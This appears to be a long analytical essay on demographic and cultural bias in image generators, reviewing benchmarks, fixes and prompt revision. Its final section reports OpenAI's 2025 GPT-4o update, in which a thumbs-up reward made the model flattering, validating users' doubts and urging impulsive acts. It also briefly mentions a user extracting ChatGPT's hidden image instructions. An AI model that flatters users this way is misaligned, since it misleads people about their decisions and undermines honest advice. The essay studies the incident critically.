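The repair, fact-augmented intervention, adds a step before the image is generated. A language model first states the racial or gender mix of the group, then turns that answer into an instruction, which is added to the original prompt and the diversity instruction. In one version the language model answers without outside sources, and in the other it uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia version did better than the original prompt alone on all three measures in the table. Step-by-step reasoning without a request for facts was less reliable. In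 one example, the model correctly noted that only men had taken part, then produced a plan for changing that in the image.

The Wikipedia version had an advantage in this test because its search used the same method and source as the benchmark's labels. If Wikipedia omits a group from an event, the benchmark and the repair will probably omit it too. DoFaiR also contains only historical events, so it doesn't test whether the extra step keeps variety for a prompt such as "a doctor". A language model asked for the facts about doctors might well return real-world statistics, which would change the target from variety to matching those statistics.

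### DivBench: scoring both kinds of error

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a small benchmark that tests for both under-diversification and over-diversification. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave sex and race open (e.g. "ceo" and "farmer"), 20 fix the sex (e.g. "pope" and "actress"), and 20 fix the race (e.g. "samurai" and "maharani"). Each model made 100 images per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled them using two sexes and four racial groups.

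Precision is the share of the pictures' labels that are correct for the prompt, so over-diversification lowers it. If the pictures for "pope" include men and women, they contain two labels, "male" and "female". Only "male" is correct, so precision is 1/2. Every correct label appears, so recall is 1/1.

Recall is the share of the correct labels that the pictures include, so under-diversification lowers it. If the pictures for "ceo" show only Western and East Asian people, both labels are correct, so precision is 2/2. Recall is 2/4 because all four racial groups are possible.

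The combined score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is 0.67 in both examples. It penalises a woman pope and a missing group of CEOs equally. The public evidently didn't see such errors as equally serious in 2024, since Google paused Gemini within days of the images of the founding fathers, while narrow defaults for occupations had lasted for years. If the formulas count each label once per prompt, as they seem to, one woman among 100 popes lowers precision as much as 50 would, and a recall of 1 wouldn't show that the mix was even.

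Nearly all of the nine models had high precision, but their recall varied widely. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall and F1 but the lowest precision. DALL·E 3 came second on F1, mainly because of its precision. Imagen 3, which Gemini used when it resumed generating images of people, was among the models that substantially under-diversified. Friedrich and colleagues also name Imagen 3 as the source of the February 2024 pictures, but Google identified the model as Imagen 2. The result shows that a model can avoid generating female popes simply by varying its output very little. It doesn't prove that Google overcorrected, because DivBench didn't test Imagen 2 and the Gemini app may treat prompts differently from the model alone.

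Friedrich and colleagues then tried three ways of diversifying Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first steered pictures toward a randomly chosen sex and race whatever the prompt, which increased variety but also changed the pictures of popes. For the other two, they first asked Llama 3, a language model, to fill in the sex and descent in a sentence about the face of the person in the prompt. They repeated this several times and took the majority answer, which one method used to steer the image model during generation and the other added to the prompt.

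Context-aware prompt rewriting got the best precision, recall and F1, ahead of both Firefly and the original Stable Diffusion 3.5. One likely reason is that image models follow explicit words more reliably than implied facts. They handle "firewoman", which states the person's gender, better than "pope", which only implies it, and rewriting can make such implied facts explicit. Prompt rewriting probably caused Google's trouble, but it can help prevent similar errors if the system checks the context first.

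### Who decides which attributes are fixed?

A context-aware method needs a list of fixed attributes, or a model that can produce one, and DivBench shows how hard such a list is to get right. It lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, though people from every inhabited continent have won Olympic medals, so a model that correctly varied the winners' race would lose precision. It gives "witch", "emperor" and "president of the united states" a fixed sex, the last because no woman has held the office, though a user may want an illustration of a future president. It also gives "Viking" a fixed race, despite the archaeological evidence from Britain.

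With 20 prompts in each category, one doubtful entry is 5% of its category. Friedrich and colleagues say they preferred careful annotation to size and checked their labels against Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts. They also acknowledge that theirs is one possible categorisation among many. For "King of France", they could list every holder of the title and confirm that all were men. That kind of check works for a title with a finite list of holders, but much less well for witches, or for desert nomads, who also have a fixed race in DivBench.

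Llama 3 probably learned many of the same conventional associations that guided the list. Its success may partly reflect shared assumptions about what a Viking looks like, so a high score doesn't show that the pictures are historically accurate.

### The proof that accuracy limits variety

Huang and colleagues argue that some of this tension is unavoidable. Their benchmark, Fact-or-Fair, uses 19 US statistics on topics such as income, crime and health. In objective queries, the model has to give a fact, such as which group has the highest rate of something. Subjective queries describe an everyday situation in which the model has to choose a person, and no group is the right answer.

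The proof concerns one query with *k* possible answers, exactly one of them correct. Let *a* be the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The other answers share the remaining 1 − *a*. Entropy, the measure of variety that OpenAI used, is highest for a given *a* when the wrong answers are equally common, so each has probability (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). The highest possible entropy is therefore

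*H*(*a*) = −*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log[(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)]

This limit on entropy is highest, at log *k*, when *a* = 1/*k*, the accuracy of random guessing, and it falls as accuracy rises above that point. With four groups, and entropy divided by log 4 so that its maximum is 1, the limit is 1 at 25% accuracy, 0.68 at 70% and 0 at 100%, because the model then names only the right group.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion assumes that fairness means equal shares, because entropy is highest when shares are equal. It also assumes that both scores apply to answers to the same query, because the trade-off exists only within each query. If a model answers two questions correctly, one with "men" and the other with "women", its accuracy is 100% and the pooled entropy of its answers is at its maximum.

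The formula gives the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy, and a model can fall below it. If a model almost always gives the same wrong answer, accuracy and variety are both low, and making the correct answer more common improves both until *a* reaches 1/*k*. Image models seem to have room to improve both. On objective queries about sex, DALL·E 3 had an average accuracy of 58.4% and an average entropy of 0.82, while the maximum at that accuracy is 0.98. With only two possible answers, each query's accuracy determines its entropy exactly. The shortfall must therefore come from averaging over queries on which DALL·E 3 gave one answer much more often than the other, possibly the wrong one in some cases.

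The proof also assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, but most prompts for pictures of people don't. Doctors, for example, vary in race and sex. A model that perfectly matched the racial mix of doctors in Nizam and Davis's worked example would have an entropy of 0.82, so moving to equal shares would make it somewhat less accurate. Doctors in OECD countries are close to evenly split by sex, so accuracy and equal shares hardly conflict there. For the sex of popes, an accurate model would have an entropy of 0, and accuracy conflicts completely with equal shares.

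Fact-or-Fair's fairness score is more lenient than entropy alone. It combines entropy, *E*, with *K*, a measure of how similar the model's answers are across queries. The published results fit the formula 1 − (1 − *E*)(1 − *K*), so a high value of either *E* or *K* produces a high score. On objective queries about sex, the image generator Midjourney had an entropy of only 0.64, but its skew was much the same from one query to the next (*K* = 0.89), so its fairness score was 0.96. A model that drew mostly men for every query could score well, so the score can't replace a count of who appears.

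### Does context-awareness escape the trade-off?

The language models tested in Fact-or-Fair gave accurate answers to objective queries and varied answers to subjective ones. On objective queries about sex, GPT-4o was right 95.6% of the time and had a fairness score of 3.1 out of 100. On ordinary subjective queries, its accuracy fell to 54.4%, close to chance, and its fairness score rose to 99.8. This pattern improves a model's overall ranking in Fact-or-Fair, because the ranking averages accuracy on objective queries with fairness on subjective ones.

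GPT-4o's results are consistent with the proof, since it favoured accuracy on some prompts and variety on others, and did poorly on the other aim each time. Context-aware rewriting makes the same choice for pictures, keeping the pope male and varying the farmer. This is enough to fix most of what went wrong with Gemini, because hardly anyone wants equal representation among popes or farmers all of one race, so nothing is lost by giving up the aim that doesn't apply.

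The model has to sort the prompts correctly, and *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) offers a way to measure this for text. Each of its benchmarks has 1,000 questions whose right answer treats two groups differently and 1,000 whose right answer treats them the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first set that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of second-set questions on which the model wrongly distinguishes between the groups. A model that gets 700 of the first set right and makes 300 such mistakes in the second scores 700/1,000, or 0.7, on both measures. A model that distinguished between the groups on every question, and did so correctly throughout the first set, would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

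Failures of sorting can come from missing knowledge or from poor judgement. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's descriptive questions because a wrong answer might only mean that the model didn't know a fact. For pictures, the gains from Wikipedia in DoFaiR suggest that knowledge is easier to supply than judgement. Judgement also shifts with wording. When Huang and colleagues put a subjective query about race in a context designed to evoke a group's typical traits, GPT-4o's choices matched the statistics 47.1% of the time, up from 29.7%.

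Even when a system sorts prompts correctly, both aims apply to some of them. Baum and Villasenor give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should reflect the people who typically live there. Neither prompt determines the race of any one passer-by, but showing every race equally often would be wrong for both. A system that labels each attribute "fixed" or "open" has no good label for such a street, or for a crew of Vikings who were nearly all Scandinavian. It needs sourced proportions, and someone has to decide how far the pictures may depart from them.

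## Prompt revision and national stereotypes

Most image products that revise prompts do so mainly to improve quality. Users tend to type only a few words, but image models produce better pictures from detailed descriptions, so a language model adds the detail. Google, in *Use prompt rewriter*, recommends its tool for higher-quality images and warns that switching it off may make them worse. Microsoft, in *Prompt transformation*, which covers DALL·E 3 on its cloud service, also lists safety and more diverse images as aims. In Microsoft's example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph with a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier, which are also what a postcard of Seattle would show. A language model expanding a prompt about a place will probably add the place's best-known sights.

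Whether revision helps depends on the user's aim. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested a rewriter on two open image models. With the rewriter, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, rose from 0.277 to 0.293 for Qwen-Image and from 0.275 to 0.308 for SANA1.5. But a user who has a particular picture in mind may lose control over it. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce target images. Automatic revision removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on that task.

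### Who can read the revised prompt

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who use an image system through its programming interface (API) can often read the revised prompt, while people who use the web page typically can't.

Even developers can't always see revised prompts or switch revision off. Microsoft always returned DALL·E 3's revised prompts but offered no way to switch revision off. Google let developers switch off the rewriter for its Imagen models, but returned the new text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. In OpenAI's API for generating images in conversations, a general language model revises the prompt, and OpenAI returns the revised text with the picture. OpenAI's current models don't return revised text in its separate API for single images, according to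 the company's *Images*. xAI, which makes the Grok models, stopped returning revised prompts around March 2026.

OpenAI retired DALL·E 3, which returned its revised prompts, in May 2026. Imagen also returned them, but Google is replacing it with Gemini image models and could shut it down as early as 17 August 2026, according to *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model*. One Gemini model has a "Thinking" step, on by default, that refines the composition before the model draws, according to Google's *Image generation with Gemini*. Such a step could add the same details as prompt revision without producing a revised prompt that outsiders can check.

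A revised prompt also doesn't reveal the instructions behind it. Popular AI reports that in December 2023 Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT's instructions for describing images. They required it to specify a gender and an ancestry for the people in a picture, with "EQUAL probability" for the different ancestries. The rule was gone a month later, and users weren't told that it had existed or that it had been removed.

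### 280 scenes in 31 contexts

Urman and colleagues used the revised prompts to find out what the language model adds when a prompt names a country. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, has 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", in 14 areas of life, including housing, work, politics and holidays. Each scene appears once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Switzerland has three pairings, in German, French and Italian. The benchmark has 8,960 prompts in total.

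The team sent all of them to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They analysed one revised prompt and one picture for each.

The first measure comes from the linguistic idea of markedness. In many pairs of categories, one is the default that needs no comment and the other gets a label, as when people say "nurse" and "male nurse". The Contextual Markedness Score (CMS) measures how far a revised prompt for a place departs from the revised prompt for the same scene with no place:

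CMS(*p*, *m*, *c*) = 1 − cos(*e*(*p*, *m*, ∅), *e*(*p*, *m*, *c*))

Here *p* is the scene, *m* is the system, *c* is the context and ∅ means no context. The function *e* turns a revised prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for the plain living room, (0.8, 0.6) for the American one and (0.6, 0.8) for the Finnish one. The cosines with the plain version are 0.8 and 0.6, so the CMS is 0.2 for the US and 0.4 for Finland. The score for a context is the average over its scenes.

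A high CMS isn't necessarily bad, because a living room in Finland should differ somewhat from a living room anywhere. The second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score (CFS), is meant to detect a small set of words that turns up whatever the subject. It starts with the words that revision added to the prompts and ranks them by how often they occur in one context and how rarely in the others. It then averages two shares:

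CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of a context's added vocabulary that scores above a threshold for distinctiveness. Spread is the share of scenes whose revised prompt contains at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words. If revision adds 1,000 different words for a country and 180 score above the threshold, prevalence is 0.18. If the revised prompts for 238 of the 280 scenes contain at least one of the top ten words, spread is 0.85. With these two values, the CFS is 0.515.

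### Snow, chalets and a koala

The US had the lowest CMS in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the UK at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts were close behind. The systems ranked the contexts fairly similarly, with any two systems putting roughly four out of five pairs of contexts in the same order.

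The low US score supports the claim that the plain prompt already leans American, but two features of the test complicate this interpretation. The plain prompts and the US prompts were both in English, while most other contexts involved translation, which can change a text. Also, when the prompt was "a family" with no country, DALL·E 3 described an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children, so the plain version isn't simply American. A revised prompt for a Finnish family would therefore count as more marked just for leaving out that mix.

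Flattening was strongest in the Swiss and Nordic contexts. All three Swiss pairings had a CFS above 0.48 in every system, and Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT-Image. At least one of the ten stock terms appeared in 77–96% of the prompts for the 280 scenes. For Switzerland, the terms included "alps", "chalet" and "snow", and for Finland, "snow", "pine" and "birch". GPT-Image placed "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings with a hint of the Finnish flag. DALL·E 3 placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground.

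Urman and colleagues read the most distinctive words for each context and found familiar stereotypes, such as pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses for Mexico. These lists are weaker evidence than the counts. The method always finds the most distinctive words, so it produces a list even for the US (skyscrapers, baseball, picket fences). Many of the words are also accurate, such as snow for Finland. The problem is how widely these details appear across topics, since snow is rarely relevant to scenes about advertising or politics.

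For the same reason, spread is more informative than the combined score. That score is a simple average, which favours contexts that are high on one component and low on the other, although the paper defends it as a way to penalise them. A context with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.85 scores 0.515, while one with 0.35 and 0.45 scores only 0.40. A geometric mean, the square root of the product, would put them almost level at 0.39 and 0.40. Switzerland and Finland rank high because of their spread, as only 15–22% of their added vocabulary is distinctive.

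### The same image model with both prompts

When a revised prompt mentions snow and the picture shows it, the image model might have drawn the snow anyway. To test the effect of revision, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to two open models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, keeping all settings the same. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

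The main test covered only the US, the UK, Australia and India, with all prompts in English, because the language of a prompt can also change the picture. Revised prompts produced pictures with higher markedness for all four countries with FLUX.2 and for three with SDXL.

That result alone is hard to interpret. In FLUX.2, the typical rise was largest for the US (0.084), although the US supposedly gets the least cultural marking. Longer prompts probably change pictures in many ways unrelated to culture. The words in the descriptions are clearer evidence. The table shows how often some of them appeared for FLUX.2.

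| Context and word | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| UK, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| UK, "rain" | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia, "desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| India, "kurta" (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| US, "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |

In each model, at least 13 words became significantly more common with revised prompts, while only one or two became rarer. Some of the words that became more common have little to do with culture, such as "sunset" and "horizon", but most name stock images of a country. Revision caused these changes, since the prompt was the only difference.

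The flattening score also rose on average, from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. These scores appear to add the two components instead of averaging them, so they can exceed 1. The UK accounts for about four-fifths of the total rise in FLUX.2. Revision flattened the UK most in this test, although it was one of the least marked countries in the main audit, so being Western and English-speaking does not protect a country from flattening.

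India was a partial exception because both image models drew Indian scenes with cultural markers even from the original prompts. FLUX.2's images included bindis, dhotis and curry. Revision added others, including marigolds and the Taj Mahal. For SDXL, India's median markedness rose from 0.775 to 0.780, which was not a statistically significant change. Switching off prompt revision would therefore remove some clichés about India but leave others.

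The test used only one revision system, GPT-Image with a small language model, and the four English-speaking contexts exclude the places with the most flattening. Urman and colleagues added a case study of Switzerland to address this. They compared translated prompts, English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and revised versions of those English prompts. Revision again introduced cultural words that translation did not, including "fondue" and "lederhosen". The lederhosen stereotype is also misplaced, since lederhosen belong mainly to Bavaria and Austria.

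In the commercial systems, on average only 33–46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. So although revision is a source of stereotypes, the image model may also add many of its own.

### System prompts that leave nothing to read

Some image models use a language model without writing a revised prompt. In Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, the language model processes the user's prompt together with a system prompt that requests details such as colour, number and position. The image generator then creates the picture from the language model's internal representation of that text and from random noise. Changing the system prompt can therefore change who appears in the picture, but there is no revised prompt for the user to inspect.

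Park and colleagues compared four models of this kind with four that use older text encoders. FLUX.2, which Urman and colleagues treated as free of prompt revision, is in the first group. The test used 1,024 prompts, ranging from plain occupations ("a botanist") to long descriptions, with ten pictures for each. The bias score averages over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out any attribute the prompt states. It runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for the most uneven mix.

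The image generators with language models followed prompts better but also had more skewed defaults. This comparison is weak evidence about system prompts, because the generators also differ in training data and size. The ranking also depends partly on which model labels the pictures. When GPT-4o labelled them, FLUX.1 Kontext, one of the older designs, scored 0.886, which is worse than SANA1.5's 0.859.

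Changing the system prompt within one model is a better test. The table gives the results for plain occupation prompts.

| Version | Qwen-Image: bias | SANA1.5: bias | Qwen-Image: match to prompt | SANA1.5: match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.272 | 0.269 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
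| Rewritten user prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.293 | 0.308 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 | 0.277 | 0.262 |

The default system prompt seems to account for little of the skew in the pictures, since removing it reduced bias by only 0.014 and 0.010. Park and colleagues did find that the default system prompts strengthened gender associations in the models' internal representations, and that text decoded from those representations matched the people in the pictures 64% of the time.

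FairPro, a proposed fix, writes a new system prompt for every request. The language model first identifies stereotypes the request might evoke, then writes instructions that vary only what the user left open. For example, if the request is for "a female data engineer", the person should stay female while her age and ethnicity vary. The method needs no training and increased generation time by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5.

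It reduced bias more than any other version in the table, though SANA1.5's pictures matched their prompts a little less well. The improvement is modest, and scores of 0.804 and 0.746 still indicate very uneven results. That unevenness is partly due to chance, since ten pictures rarely split evenly.

The fixed fairness instruction made bias slightly worse in both models, so a general request for fairness in a system prompt does not guarantee a better mix. Rewriting the user's prompt hardly helped either. In one example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the setting but leaves the doctor's sex and ethnicity unspecified. Friedrich and colleagues succeeded with rewrites that named a specific sex and descent, which may explain the difference.

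### Requests that contradict a stereotype

In theory, users could solve the problem themselves by stating what they want. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tested whether this works as well when the request contradicts a stereotype as when it matches one. They turned stereotypes from two collections of human-written sentences into 1,831 sets of three prompts. In each set, one prompt leaves the attribute open ("a mover helping with relocation"), one asks for the stereotype (a man) and one asks for its opposite (a woman).

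With the open prompts, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%. The researchers had chosen the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705 candidates, because Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype in them, so the 52% is not a general rate. They then gave the same open prompts to three other generators. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most stereotypical, the averages were 3.2 for Stable Diffusion 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, 3.4 for Qwen-Image and 3.5 for GPT Image 2. For a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four drew a white couple.

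Explicit requests worked much better when they agreed with the default. In scenes where all three of its open pictures had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It still drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures where the prompt asked for the opposite. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern, so the way the researchers chose the scenes doesn't explain it. A strong default can therefore stop a model from following the prompt, and extra words from a user or a rewriter won't always overcome it.

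Dai and colleagues also tried steering, which changes the internal representation of the prompt. They encode a text for the stereotype, such as "a man mover helping with relocation", and one for its opposite, then subtract the first from the second. The difference is a direction, *d*, which they add to the representation *e* of the open prompt:

*e*′ = *e* + *αd*

The number *α* sets the strength, and they used 2. They gave each picture that still fit the open prompt 100 × (1 − *b*/5) points, where *b* is its stereotype rating, and gave the rest zero. A fitting picture with a rating of 2 thus gets 60 points.

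| Method on Qwen-Image | Stereotype rating | Still fits the prompt | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting, no stereotype given | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting, stereotype looked up | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Rewriting, correct stereotype given | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering, correct stereotype given | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |

Both methods helped most when the researchers supplied the stereotype that matched the prompt. When the system had to look it up in a database, it retrieved the right stereotype only 40% of the time and gained at most 2.9 points. When the researchers removed the right stereotype from the database, every method did worse than making no change. A product would usually be in one of the last two situations, because the stereotype a new prompt will evoke isn't known in advance. Scores from a second judge, which had played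 no part in building the benchmark, also showed less stereotyping but no significant gain in the combined score.

The score also rates pictures one at a time, so a model does best by always drawing the opposite of the stereotype. One of the benchmark's scenes is a person sprinting on a track, with a Black sprinter as the stereotype and a white one as the opposite. A model that drew only white sprinters would get full marks. Dai and colleagues warn that their labels don't define a correct mix of people, and steering that follows those labels could just replace one narrow default with another.

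### Local detail or an American default?

In the test by Urman and colleagues, original prompts for the US produced no culturally distinctive words, which suggests that the image models' plain pictures already look fairly American. If a developer stopped adding national detail to get rid of the koala, a living room in Helsinki might drift toward that default, especially if the developer had kept only English captions in the training data. An instruction to avoid clichés could have a similar effect, as when it made GPT Image-1's cars more alike in the test by Choi and colleagues.

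Nationality is also hard to show without clichés. In IMPLICIT-Bench, Qwen-Image drew both of two contrasting nationalities recognisably in at most 7% of cases. An office in Romania may look much like one in Hungary, so a picture can be accurate without being recognisable. If users or automatic scores reward pictures that visibly match "in Romania", adding a flag or an Orthodox church is an easy way to get a higher rating.

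The dilemma is less severe than it seems, because a rewriter can add national detail without repeating it in every scene. For China, Ukraine and Romania, revision added many distinctive words but mostly kept them to scenes where they were relevant. A rewriter can put sarmale, Romanian cabbage rolls, on a holiday table without also putting them in a courtroom. But details confined to relevant scenes can still be stereotypical. China's distinctive words included dragons, bamboo and pagodas.

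Urman and colleagues deliberately don't define a good picture of Finland or Egypt. They argue that this requires working with the people whose cultures appear in the pictures, and that researchers shouldn't decide it for them. Their team came from 12 national backgrounds, and native speakers checked the translations, but the researchers themselves judged which words were stereotypes.

Other researchers have asked the people concerned. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Rida Qadri and colleagues treated members of South Asian communities as experts on the failures of image models, and concluded that the models can reproduce an outsider's view of the region. *"I Don't See Myself Represented Here at All"* (2025), by Sourojit Ghosh and colleagues, examines how people of different nationalities and gender identities experienced harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion.

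People from one country may well disagree about what represents them. Prompts about Finland written in Swedish, a minority language there, got the same snow and pine trees as those written in Finnish, though Finland's Swedish speakers might want something else. People could act on such disagreements more easily with revised prompts than with pictures. If the product displayed the revised prompt, a Finnish reader could delete "snow-dusted" from the description of the lawyer's street in seconds.

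## GPT-4o in 2025: a flattering default and its withdrawal

A text generator's defaults include how much it praises people and how readily it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI changed both in ChatGPT by retraining GPT-4o, then withdrew the change within days.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account,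 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### How rewards can favour flattery

In post-training, OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the balance of these weights determines how flattering the model is, without anyone having to decide that directly.

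The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. This signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer sets out the risks, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The main reward gives the frank answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. Half of users would give the frank answer a thumbs-up, and 90% would give one to the flattering answer. If *M* is the main reward, *F* the thumbs-up rate and *w* the weight on feedback, the total reward is

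*R* = *M* + *wF*

With no weight on feedback, the frank answer leads by 0.20. With *w* = 1, the frank answer totals 1.30 and the flattering one 1.50, so training favours the flattering answer. The order reverses above *w* = 0.5, where the flattering answer's 0.40 lead in feedback is halved and cancels the frank answer's 0.20 lead in the main reward.

OpenAI blames more than the feedback signal. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier chats and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model too flattering. To illustrate this with the same example, suppose *w* is only 0.3 and a second, unrelated change adds 0.10 to the flattering answer's score.

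A common form of reinforcement learning also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, the share of frank answers after training is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*β*))

where *d* is the frank answer's lead in total reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, here 0.05.

| Rewards in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Frank answers after training |
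|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 98% |
| With feedback (*w* = 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 83% |
| With the second change | 0.80 | 0.70 | 88% |
| With both | 0.95 | 0.97 | 40% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find that the model was still frank more than 80% of the time. With both changes together, most answers would be flattering. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or its exact method, so the example shows only that OpenAI's explanation is plausible.

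Users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down when they read it, before they have acted on it. If the model praises a plan for a restaurant, the restaurant may take two years to fail. OpenAI accepted this criticism in its first account, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when flattering advice turns out badly and the user notices, but it helps less when the user goes on enjoying the flattery. Training on people's preferences can also cause a separate problem by narrowing the range of what a model writes.

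The role of memory is less clear. OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI tests a model offline on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The April update generally did well on these tests. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

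The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had also added thumbs data to the training rewards, so flattery that raised the reward in training could also improve the test results. A test that resembles the training reward can confirm that training worked as designed, but it is a poor way to find out whether the design was wrong. Shen and colleagues had a related problem with image models, where training changed how a classifier labelled a face without changing how the face looked to people.

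OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users and were not designed to catch encouraging replies to a well-meaning person's bad idea.

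OpenAI released the update because users who tried it had reacted well, but later said this was the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

This criticism is easier to make in hindsight. The testers' comment that the model felt "slightly off" didn't identify a fault, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out fine. GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT in about a year. If testers often feel uneasy about a new personality, always deferring to them would block many good changes. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because staff already knew about the risk.

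### What OpenAI changed in its launch process

OpenAI announced that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, would now be treated like other safety risks. Such problems could block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. For some updates, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback before release.

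OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

Outsiders can check this last promise in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In June 2025, the company disclosed that it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In January 2026, OpenAI used the system prompt to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, it announced another update to make the model's tone "more measured and grounded".

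These notes are better than an unannounced change, but they describe the changes almost entirely in adjectives. A reader can't tell from "more measured" whether the model agrees with mistaken users less often. The notes also show that OpenAI still adjusts defaults to suit users' immediate preferences. In January 2026, it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at its Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened reasoning at the Extended setting, and OpenAI corrected this in February.

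### GPT-4o's return and the menu of personalities

In its first account of the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised to let users choose from several default personalities.

OpenAI changed the default again in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o. After users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to switch models for tasks such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

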